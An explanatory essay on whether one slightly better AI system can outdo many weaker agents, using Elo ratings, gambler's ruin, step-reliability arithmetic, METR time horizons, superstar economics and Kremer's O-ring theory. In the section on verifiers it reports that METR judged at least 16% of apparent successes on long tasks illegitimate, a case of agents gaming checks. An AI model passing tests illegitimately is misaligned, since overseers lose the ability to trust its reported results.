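# Can one slightly better AI system outdo many weaker agents at a narrow task, and does such excellence cost breadth?

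## What the claim says and how a lead in skill is measured

One strong agent sometimes beats many weaker ones who pool their efforts. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by internet vote. AI developers face a similar comparison when they choose between one expensive model and a thousand copies of a cheap one. The comparison also raises a political fear that whoever has a slightly better system could prevail over everyone else combined.

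The claim behind that fear has four premises. People tend to assert them in one breath, but each needs its own evidence.

Premise 1: In some narrow tasks, a small gap in capability produces a large gap in results.

Premise 2: Adding more of the weaker agents does not close the gap in results.

Premise 3: Winning such a task can bring wider power.

Premise 4: Excellence at one task costs breadth, so the best system at that task will tend to be worse at many others.

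The fear depends on the first three premises. Premise 4 mostly weakens it, because a system that is excellent at one task and poor at others may win at that task but gain little from winning.

Premises 1 and 2 can each hold without the other. An accountant who is slightly better than all rivals may win most of the lucrative clients, but a large accounting firm will still prepare more tax returns than that accountant can. (The firm is an example from AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of how groups outperform individuals.) Premise 2 can also hold where premise 1 fails. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sketches three scenarios. In one of them, which is not a forecast, the returns to thinking are logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of progress. Millions of copies of the mathematician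 John von Neumann would then accomplish little more than one copy. Smarter machines would also add almost nothing, so nobody would gain a massive lead.

### The terms

An agent is anything that pursues a task by choosing actions, such as a person, a program, or one running copy of an AI model. A thousand running copies of a model are therefore a thousand agents. Yudkowsky prefers the word "agency", to include well-coordinated groups, but that usage would hide the disputed comparison between one agent and many. It is better to treat a coordinated group as several agents that share a goal and combine their work through voting, discussion, division of labour or a leader.

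A narrow task, such as playing chess or searching a piece of code for flaws, has a fixed goal and a limited range of situations. Generality is the range of tasks at which a system is competent. The capability gap is the difference in skill between two agents at one task, and it can be measured in rating points, error rates or standard deviations.

People arguing about AI often confuse two senses of "multiplier". One is the number of ordinary agents needed to match a single agent's own work, and the other is how much a single agent increases the output of others. Suppose an ordinary agent finds one software flaw a day and a stronger agent working alone finds twenty. If twenty ordinary agents together would find the same twenty flaws, the stronger agent has a multiplier of 20 in the first sense. Now suppose a manager finds no flaws but directs a hundred ordinary agents so well that each finds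 1.2 a day instead of one. The manager also adds twenty flaws a day, but that contribution depends on the number of workers. It would be zero with no workers and two hundred a day with a thousand.

The first kind of system replaces weaker agents, while the second kind manages them and so depends on having them. The owner of a system that is valuable only as a manager still needs many workers, and an opponent with more workers may do better even with a worse manager. The word "multiplier" is best used only for replacement. It means the number of weaker agents whose joint result equals that of one stronger agent. The manager's contribution can be called "leverage". A task may have no multiplier, because no number of weaker agents can match the stronger one. In that case, premise 2 holds in its strongest form.

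### Skill and outcome

In the phrase "slightly better, massively ahead", "slightly better" describes skill and "massively ahead" describes an outcome. A small lead in skill can produce a large or small lead in results, depending on the rule that converts one into the other. For example, an election gives the whole office to a candidate with 51% of the vote, while piecework pays a worker who is 2% faster 2% more.

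Whether one system is only "slightly" better than another depends on the scale used. If two systems answer 98% and 99% of questions correctly, the difference can accurately be described as one percentage point, which sounds trivial, or as a halving of the errors, which sounds substantial. Anyone who says that a small gap had a large effect should therefore say on which scale the gap was small, and should have picked that scale before seeing the effect.

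Chess has the most thoroughly worked-out scale of this kind. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it for the United States Chess Federation and described it in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). The stronger player does not always win, because everyone has good days and bad days. Elo assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around an average, and the rating is an estimate of that average. Nobody can observe the quality of a performance directly, so the estimate is based on results against opponents whose ratings are estimated the same way.

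In the form most people now use, the formula is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, and E is the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. Rearranged, it says that the stronger player's points and the weaker player's points stand in the ratio 10^(d/400) to 1. A lead of 400 points therefore means ten points scored for every one conceded.

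According to course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the divisor of 400 was chosen for convenience. American chess already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and it was appealing for the stronger player's expected share of the points at that distance to be a round number, about 75%. A divisor of twice the class width gives 76%, which was close enough.

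The World Chess Federation, FIDE, works from a printed table in its rating regulations (FIDE (2023)), and the table differs a little from the formula at large gaps:

| Rating gap | Ratio of points scored | Expected score by the formula | Expected score in the FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 92% |
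| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 100% |

The discrepancy at 400 points arises because Elo used a bell curve, while the formula uses a slightly different curve with fatter tails. If each player's performances have a standard deviation of 200 points, the difference between two players' performances has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283. A lead of 400 points is then 1.41 standard deviations, and under the normal distribution the favourite performs better in 92% of cases.

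Real results follow either version only roughly. *The Elo rating system*, an article on the chess news site ChessBase, reports that favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games where the gap was exactly 400 points, which is less than the formula predicts. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested the formula on about 2.1 million tournament games between people and also found that underdogs do somewhat better than predicted. In nearly 100,000 games between chess programs, however, the stronger program scored more than predicted. This slightly supports premise 1 for machines, though the deviations are modest and the formula remains a decent approximation for both people and programs.

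An expected score also differs from the chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. Berg fitted a second equation for the frequency of draws, which gives a draw rate of about 32% when a player rated 2600 has the white pieces against a player rated 2400. If we ignore the advantage of moving first, which Berg puts at about 35 points, the 76% in the table breaks down into 60% wins, 32% draws and 8% losses.

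In chess, a lead can reasonably be called slight if it is well under 200 rating points, the width of one class on Elo's scale. Elo kept this traditional width and set it equal to one standard deviation of a single player's performances, so the weakest player in a class on a good day plays about as well as the strongest on a bad one. The whole scale, from novices below 1200 to world title contenders above 2600, covers at least seven classes.

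By this standard a 100-point lead is slight. It yields 64% of the points in a single game, which is an edge but not a massive one. Elo's formula alone therefore does not establish premise 1. For a small rating gap to produce a large result, something beyond the single game is needed, such as a long series of games or a prize that goes entirely to the winner.

Ratings are calculated from results, so the statement that a 400-point lead produces ten times the points is close to a definition. It cannot be used to judge whether small improvements in an agent have large effects. That requires a measure of the gap that does not depend on results, such as the rate of errors per move or the computing power used in training.

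### Why a rating stays inside its task

Elo was explicit that the numbers are arbitrary and that only the differences between them matter. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. A player rated 2800 is therefore not "twice as good" as one rated 1400, just as 28°C is not twice as hot as 14°C.

Rating differences are meaningful only among players connected by games, either directly or through shared opponents. FIDE has separate regulations for rapid and blitz chess, its faster forms (FIDE (2021)), so even a change in the time limit requires a new measurement. The programs in Berg's data have ratings between 2901 and 3496, but those ratings come from games between programs. Subtracting Magnus Carlsen's 2872 from a program's 3400 therefore doesn't measure the gap between them, although everyone agrees about who would win.

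Rating leads cannot be compared across different tasks. Elo's method works for any activity in which competitors meet in pairs, and a 200-point lead means an expected score of 76% in Go just as in chess. But the two leads may not have been equally hard to build or be worth the same to their holders, and neither lead is evidence of skill at a third task. This matters most for premises 3 and 4, because a system's rating at one task cannot show how general it is, and a lead in rating points does not measure power.

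### Three ways of being better

A rating compresses every kind of superiority into one number. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds, and premise 2 depends heavily on which one is meant. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, according to the definition that the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from Bostrom. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom was describing very general systems far beyond anything human, but the categories are still useful for a narrow task and a small lead because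 they distinguish thinking faster, thinking in greater numbers and thinking better.

Speed and numbers are nearly interchangeable for work that divides cleanly, but *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a case where speed helps much more. Someone who thinks and types ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. A group has to split the task, loses effort to communication, and cannot finish any single piece as quickly as a fast individual. The post concludes that a comparable fast system can do at least as well as a collective at anything. It considers one possible exception, diversity of knowledge, but dismisses it on the ground that a fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

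The argument is sound within its scope, but it depends heavily on the word "comparable". It compares one agent at ten times normal speed with ten agents at normal speed. An agent that is only 10% faster than its rivals loses to two of them on work that can be divided.

The case that many weaker agents can't match a better one is strongest when a task depends on quality of thought. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, applies Bostrom's categories of superintelligence to corporations and finds that they come closest to the collective kind. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such jobs can be split into parts that individual people can do. But the site's article suggests that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded.

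Nobody has run that experiment. On the scale physicists would use, Einstein was more than slightly better than an average physicist. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that this scale is too narrow, and that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is small on a scale wide enough to include much simpler and much more powerful minds. Both comparisons can be right, but the example supports premise 1 only for someone who has already adopted the wider scale.

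The word "average" also matters. A random group of ten thousand physicists would include some outstanding ones, and the group might only need to recognise them. Copies of one AI model are more like ten thousand identical average physicists, with no outstanding one among them.

People also disagree about what Einstein had that the others lacked. According to a 2006 letter in Physics Today, he had more than intuition. He held two convictions that were not consensus views at the time, the relativity of inertial frames and atomism, and was independent enough to risk his career on them. If that is correct, the ten thousand might fail because they agree with one another too much. A group could try to fix that by paying some members to pursue unpopular ideas, but reorganising would not make up for a lack of intellect.

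The enormous growth in the number of scientists offers an ambiguous historical test of the claim. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that additional scientists now accomplish roughly nothing. The commenter blamed organisation, arguing that a field can absorb only so many new results, however many people work in it. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and that general relativity could be discovered only once. The counts fit both explanations, so they don't show whether better organisation would make the large group more productive or whether even a second Einstein would find less to do.

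Bostrom's own scheme further qualifies premise 2. The three forms differ in what they can do directly, but each could in time build the others, so they can all reach the same things indirectly. Ten thousand average physicists who cannot find general relativity might still train a student or build a machine that can, though this would not help them in a contest with a deadline.

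## How a small edge at each step becomes a large lead

A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent scores only 64% per game on average, so a massive lead has to come from something beyond a single game. A small advantage can grow into a large one when the contest is repeated, when a task requires every one of many steps to succeed, or when whoever comes first takes the whole prize. This growth is called compounding, and it is calculated differently in each case.

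### Repeated contests

Suppose two sides start with N points each, and in every round the loser hands one point to the winner until somebody has none left. Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem. If the stronger side wins each round with probability p and the weaker side with probability q = 1 − p, the stronger side takes everything with probability

P = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^N)

The formula follows from P(i), the stronger side's chance of final victory when it holds i points. After one more round it holds i + 1 points with probability p, or i − 1 with probability q, so P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + q × P(i − 1). Rearranging shows that each additional point increases the chance of victory by q/p times as much as the previous point did. These shrinking increases raise the chance from 0, with no points, to 1, with all 2N points, and summing the first N of them gives the formula.

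The odds of winning the contest equal the odds of winning one round, raised to the power N. A side with a 52% chance per round has odds of 1.083 to 1. With 10 points each (N = 10), its odds of winning the contest are 2.2 to 1, or a 69% chance. With 50 points each, they are 55 to 1, or 98%. In that longer contest, an edge of 14 Elo points per round becomes an overall lead of almost 700 Elo points.

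Raising the stronger side's chance of winning takes many more rounds. The 10-point contest lasts about 95 rounds on average and the 50-point contest about 1,200. If the edge is halved, to 51% per round, both sides must start with 100 points for the stronger side to reach the same 98%, and the contest lasts about 4,800 rounds. The weaker side therefore does better with few rounds and high stakes. If it can put all its points on a single round, it keeps a 48% chance of winning however many points the two sides hold.

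Extra reserves help the weaker side less than one might expect. In a fair game, a side with 10 points beats a side with 50 only one time in six. If the smaller side has a 52% chance of winning each round, it wins the game 56% of the time. Even against an opponent with unlimited points, it has a 55% chance of never going broke. This arithmetic is some of the best support for premise 2, that numbers do not close the gap. But it assumes that the larger side risks its points one at a time and at unchanged odds, so it does not apply to five opponents who can attack together or check each other's moves.

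### Chains of steps

A small edge can compound even without an opponent. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability s, and a single failure ruins the whole task (economists call the general case weakest-link production). If the failures are independent, the agent finishes with probability s^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has even odds of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has even odds of finishing a task of about 693.

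| Steps in the task | Chance of finishing at 99% per step | Chance of finishing at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 69 | 50% | 93% |
| 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 693 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5,000 | practically 0% | 0.7% |

The better agent's lead is widest at the task lengths in the middle of the table. The two agents are practically equal over one step, and both almost always fail over 5,000 steps. A slight edge in reliability makes a large difference only when the task is of a length that the better agent can usually complete and the worse one usually can't.

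How large the second agent's advantage looks also depends on the scale used. It is only 0.9 percentage points more accurate, but it makes a tenth as many errors, and its even-odds length is ten times as great. That length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate only doubles the length, while the success rate at a fixed length can rise much more sharply.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this arithmetic to argue that tests made of short tasks hide progress. To isolate the effect of length, they gave language models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then named words from it turn after turn and asked for a running total. The models only had to look up each number and add it, which requires no planning or outside knowledge.

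All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones. This is better evidence for premise 1 than any chess rating, because first-step accuracy measures the gap separately from the final result. It is a coarse measure, though, because a hundred trials can't reliably distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%.

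Sinha and colleagues then measured the longest list of numbers each leading model of 2025 could add correctly in one go at least 80% of the time, with room to reason first. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the chance of getting all n steps right is s^n, where s is the accuracy per step, GPT-5 was right on 99.990% of steps and Claude-4 Sonnet on 99.948%, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points produced a fivefold lead.

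The formula overestimates how well some models perform, because it assumes that s stays constant. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in a model's record of its earlier turns, the model made more new mistakes, and it did worse the more errors they planted. Even models with over 200 billion parameters had this weakness. A less reliable agent of this kind therefore makes more errors to begin with, and seeing them in its record leads it to make still more. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

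None of this is evidence for or against premise 2. Adding up a list is easy to divide, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge about their single-turn test, so ten weaker models could each add up a tenth of the list.

### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on more realistic chains of steps. It estimates how long human experts need for a set of software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human completion time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve falls to 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter.

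The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggests that an agent behaves roughly as if it had a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The formula is again s^n, with n counting minutes instead of steps.

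If the failure rate is constant, the horizon at 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the horizon at 50%, and the horizon at 99% should be about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first data, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human performance did not fit. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded only about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the human curve mixes people of different ability.

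By February 2026, a new analysis had persuaded Ord to replace the constant half-life with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A k of 1 gives a constant half-life, while a k below 1 means that failure becomes less likely the further a task has gone. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The change matters a great deal at high reliability. For an agent that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, a constant rate implies 99% success on tasks of about ten minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies it only on tasks of about 40 seconds. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits about equally well and gives a third answer, so the true task length for 99% success remains unknown.

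*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) raises a deeper objection to both readings. It proves that curves like these cannot show whether failure becomes more or less likely within a task, because tasks also differ from each other. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent then succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate based on the one-hour result would predict only 4% success on four-hour tasks, so the curve flattens even though the failure rate within each task is constant.

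Repeated attempts at the same task suggest that such differences are large. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only cause of failure, far more tasks should give mixed results. Often the agent can't do the task at all. To that extent, a better agent is ahead because it can do things the weaker one can't, and small edges at each step explain less of its lead than Ord's first model implied.

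Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models and found that they did worse on the same opening steps when the full task was twice as long. This means s can fall as n grows, which would make long tasks harder than s^n predicts. Most of the effect seems to come from the longer lists that the longer task put in the prompt.

Time horizons doubled about every 207 days, according to the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Such estimates are uncertain partly because METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest.

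METR added longer tasks in its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's summary of the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons now double every 3.6 months.

At that pace, a developer who is six months ahead has an agent with about 3.2 times the horizon of its rivals' agents. On a task where the leader succeeds half the time, a follower would succeed 11% of the time if the half-life is constant, or 25% of the time on a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6. The gap is large in both cases, but its size depends on which curve is right, and the data do not establish that.

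Time horizons also have problems as a measure of skill. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

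A more practical complaint is that ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own update found a similar weakness in work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long horizon seems to show a lead on tasks with checkable answers, but not necessarily on other work.

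### Undivided prizes

A small edge can also produce a large lead at once if rewards rise steeply enough with skill. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent could produce very large differences in income. Listeners do not see several mediocre singers as a substitute for one excellent one, so they will pay extra for quality. A recording also costs about the same to make whether a thousand people buy it or a million, so the best singer can serve much of the market alone. A singer who can charge 10% more and reach ten times the audience earns eleven times as much.

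The largest gaps require both parts. Rosen observed that a surgeon who saves 10% more patients than other surgeons can probably charge a premium of more than 10%. But that surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, so the others stay in business. Software is more like the recording because its owner can copy it, though each running copy of a large AI model needs computing power.

In a race, the first to arrive takes the whole prize, however small the margin. The value of a lead depends on its size relative to chance variation. Suppose one trading firm reacts a millionth of a second faster than its rival on average. If each firm's reaction times have a standard deviation of ten millionths of a second, the faster firm wins 53% of the races. If the standard deviation is one millionth, the faster firm wins 76%, and at a tenth of a millionth it wins almost all of them.

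Traders on stock exchanges run races of this kind. When news makes a quoted price out of date, fast traders rush to trade at the old price before whoever offered it can withdraw the offer. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied 43 days of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. These messages include attempts that arrived too late, which ordinary trading records leave out, so the researchers could identify the losers as well as the winners.

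Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London companies. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses. The average race was worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change), but races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that races in the world's stock markets put roughly $5 billion a year at stake.

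This is good evidence that tiny differences in speed can be worth a lot of money, but weaker evidence that the best competitor wins everything, because the same six firms also did most of the losing. Speed seems to put a firm among the few that can compete at all, and luck still matters a good deal among them.

### Where compounding fails

A small edge compounds most when a task has many steps, little luck, no ceiling on performance, no chance to recover from mistakes and a prize that isn't shared. It can still compound without all five conditions (in the gambler's ruin, a side can win back lost points), but each condition fails in some familiar tasks.

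Football matches have too few goals for a small edge to decide the result reliably. Suppose one team scores 1.5 goals a match on average and its opponent 1.25, and goals arrive at random. The better team wins 43% of the matches, draws 25% and loses 32%. A basketball team with the same 20% advantage, say averaging 120 points to 100, nearly always wins, because luck averages out over many more scores.

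Rules can also be designed to make luck outweigh a small edge. If an exchange held every order for a random time of up to ten milliseconds, a firm with a lead of ten microseconds would beat its rival only 50.1% of the time. The firm would still be faster, but it would have little reason to pay for the speed.

Any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and extra skill can't win a game against someone who has. Top-level chess is somewhat similar because so many games are drawn. If the stronger player wins 10% of the games, loses 5% and draws the rest, that player is ahead after a 12-game match only 52% of the time, and the score is level 29% of the time. With the same two-to-one ratio of wins to losses and no draws, the stronger player would be ahead 82% of the time. In the 2018 world championship, Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 games, and Carlsen kept the title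 by winning faster tie-break games, in which players make more mistakes. Draws would only make a match longer if play could continue until one side was far enough ahead, but real matches can't go on indefinitely.

In programming, an agent can often recover from a failed step. A verifier is a test, person or program that can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a verifier catches nine out of ten failed steps and the agent redoes each one until it passes. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step then performs almost like a 99.9% reliable agent without a verifier. On a task of 100 steps, these two agents would finish 37% and 90% of the time without the verifier, but 90% and 99% of the time with it, so the better agent loses most of its lead. Voting among several agents may have a similar effect if it removes errors at each step.

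The verifier has to be hard to fool. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. Recovering from mistakes also depends on the agent's skill. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that older agents tended to repeat actions that had failed, while newer ones adapted.

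Finally, much work is paid by the piece. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them among a thousand people. If a client pays only when all thousand answers are right, an agent with 99.9% accuracy gets paid 37% of the time, and an agent with 99% accuracy almost never does. If the client pays for each correct answer, the first agent receives 999 payments on average and the second receives 990.

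## How many weaker agents one better agent is worth

If a client pays for each correct answer, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time is worth only about 1.01 agents that are right 99% of the time. If the client pays only for sets of a thousand answers that are all correct, the better agent is worth about 8,500 of the weaker ones, provided each agent works through whole sets alone. The number of weaker agents that one better agent is worth therefore depends on how the task combines agents' work as well as on the gap in capability.

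The psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted tasks by this rule of combination. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, traced a group's output to the task, the members' resources and motivation, and the way they coordinate, and he developed the scheme in a 1972 book. The course notes *Task performance* list his five types and the best result that a group can expect from each:

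| Type of task | How contributions combine | Example | Best result for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | They add up | Tug of war | More than its best member |
| Compensatory | The group averages them | Estimating a weight | Better than most members |
| Disjunctive | The group adopts one answer | Solving a puzzle | As good as its best member |
| Conjunctive | Every member has to succeed | Climbing on one rope | As good as its worst member |
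| Discretionary | The group decides for itself | Planning a trip | Depends on the rule it picks |

Real groups usually fall short of these results. *Group Size* (Jorgensen, 1973) uses Steiner's formula, in which actual productivity equals potential productivity minus process losses. A calculation based on potential productivity therefore gives the minimum number of weaker agents needed to match one better agent, and a real group would need more.

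### Work that adds up or averages out

On an additive task, the multiplier is the ratio of the individual outputs. A worker who is 10% faster than the others is worth 1.1 of them, so premise 2, that adding weaker agents does not make up for the difference in ability, is false here.

The same 10% can be worth far more if the work can't be divided. Suppose a job takes 100 days and each step depends on the one before. The faster worker finishes in 91 days, while no number of ordinary workers can finish before day 100, so in a race to complete the job, the faster worker is worth more than any number of them. Yudkowsky suspects that much research is like this, and observes that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast. Intel may expect its best discoveries to build on ones it hasn't made yet. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested to him that Intel might also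 be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

Averaging favours larger groups, but less strongly than adding does. If members' errors are independent, the average of n estimates has a typical error √n times smaller than that of a single estimate. An agent whose errors are half as large is therefore worth four others, and one whose errors are a tenth as large is worth a hundred. Averaging does not remove errors that all the members share, so shared errors can greatly increase the number of weaker agents needed to match the better one.

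### Tasks where only the best answer counts

A larger group is more likely to solve a puzzle, even if its members never speak to each other. Hoppe, in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, tested Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon's model of this effect. If each member solves the puzzle with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of N members will solve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

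Suppose the weaker agents' results follow a bell curve, and the stronger agent's typical result lies d standard deviations above their mean. A single weaker try matches or beats that result with probability 1 − Φ(d), where Φ(d) is the share of the bell curve below d. On average, it takes 1/(1 − Φ(d)) weaker tries to get one result that good.

| Gap in standard deviations (d) | Average number of tries for a match | Tries for an even chance of a match | Average number if the tails are fatter |
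|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 44 | 30 | 39 |
| 3 | 741 | 513 | 232 |
| 4 | 31,600 | 21,900 | 1,400 |

The last column replaces the bell curve with the curve behind the modern Elo formula, stretched to the same standard deviation. The choice of curve hardly matters at a gap of two, but it changes the answer more than twentyfold at a gap of four. The two curves differ mainly in how often they produce very rare results. Estimating that frequency takes a great many tries, so any multiplier in the thousands is a rough guess.

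The number also depends on how much the weaker agents' results vary. If they become twice as consistent without improving on average, a gap of two standard deviations grows to four, and the group needs 31,600 tries instead of 44. So ten thousand varied physicists might succeed where ten thousand copies of an average one would not. The tries must also be independent, because agents that share errors mostly repeat each other's failures.

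A better agent's advantage over weaker ones grows as the problem gets harder. Suppose two kinds of agent have equally spread results, but the stronger kind's average is two standard deviations higher. If the target is the weaker agents' average, the stronger agent reaches it 98% of the time, and five or six weaker agents have about the same chance that at least one of them will. If the target is four standard deviations above that average, the stronger agent reaches it only 2.3% of the time, but matching that chance takes about 730 weaker agents. Someone who compares two systems on easy problems will therefore underestimate how many copies of the worse one they would need on hard problems.

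All of this holds only if a verifier can pick out the best answer. A group that chooses among its answers at random does no better than one average member. Checking the answers can also cost more than producing them. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge an answer, 741 answers take more than 120 hours, and hiring the stronger agent might be cheaper.

If a weaker agent has no chance of success, no number of tries is enough. But it is hard to establish that the chance is zero. An agent that succeeds 0.3% of the time will still fail a thousand times in a row in about one case out of twenty. So after a thousand failures, success might take a few hundred tries on average, or it might never come. The tasks on which METR's GPT-5 agent always failed could include tasks it can never do as well as tasks it would rarely complete. The distinction stops mattering when the chance is extremely small,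 as with guessing a 50-digit number, because no group could ever make enough guesses.

### Tasks that one mistake can ruin

On a conjunctive task, extra members can make the result worse. For example, adding a climber to a roped party can only slow it down. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on such tasks and named it after the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

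Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, defined a worker's skill, q, as the share of a product's full value that it can be expected to keep after the worker has done one task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, a certain loss of 5% of its value, or an even chance of losing 10%. If we leave out machinery, the expected output of a chain of n workers is

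output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Since the skills multiply, one very poor worker can spoil the work of everyone else.

In a chain of 50 steps, a team of workers who are each 95% reliable makes a sound product about 8% of the time (0.95^50), while a team at 99% succeeds about 60% of the time. Kremer assumed that extra workers cannot replace skill within a chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot stand in for a good one. But a firm can run the whole chain as often as it likes, and about eight teams at 95% will make as many sound products as one team at 99%. That number rises steeply with the length of the chain, to about 3,800 teams at 200 steps. Running more chains does not help when the product has to work the first time, as in a shuttle launch.

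One excellent worker adds very little to a weak team. Replacing one 95% worker with a 99% worker raises the weak team's success rate by 0.3 percentage points, from 7.7% to 8.0%. The same replacement adds 2.4 points in a team where everyone else is at 99%. Firms with skilled workers will therefore pay the most for another one, and Kremer concluded that workers of similar skill will end up working together. A strong agent gets the full benefit of its reliability only if it does every step itself or has colleagues who are just as reliable.

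Kremer's theory could explain some surprisingly large multipliers. He cites a historian's finding that in early twentieth-century cotton mills, one New England worker did the work of 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German workers or nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China, using the same equipment. People seem unlikely to differ that much in ability, but over 50 steps, a difference of less than 4% in reliability is enough to produce a sixfold difference in output. Kremer concedes that each of the facts his model fits may have other causes, so the mills illustrate his theory but don't confirm it.

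The multiplier also shrinks quickly if workers can detect mistakes. Kremer describes a version in which they inspect each item before doing more work on it, as Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if his assistants had done the rest acceptably. If a team finds each mistake at once, throws the item away and starts again, workers who get 95% of steps right need an average of 240 steps to finish a 50-step product. Workers who get 99% right need 65, so the multiplier falls from about 8 to 3.7. If they can redo the failed step and keep the earlier work, the averages are 52.6 and 50.5 steps, and the multiplier is 1.04.

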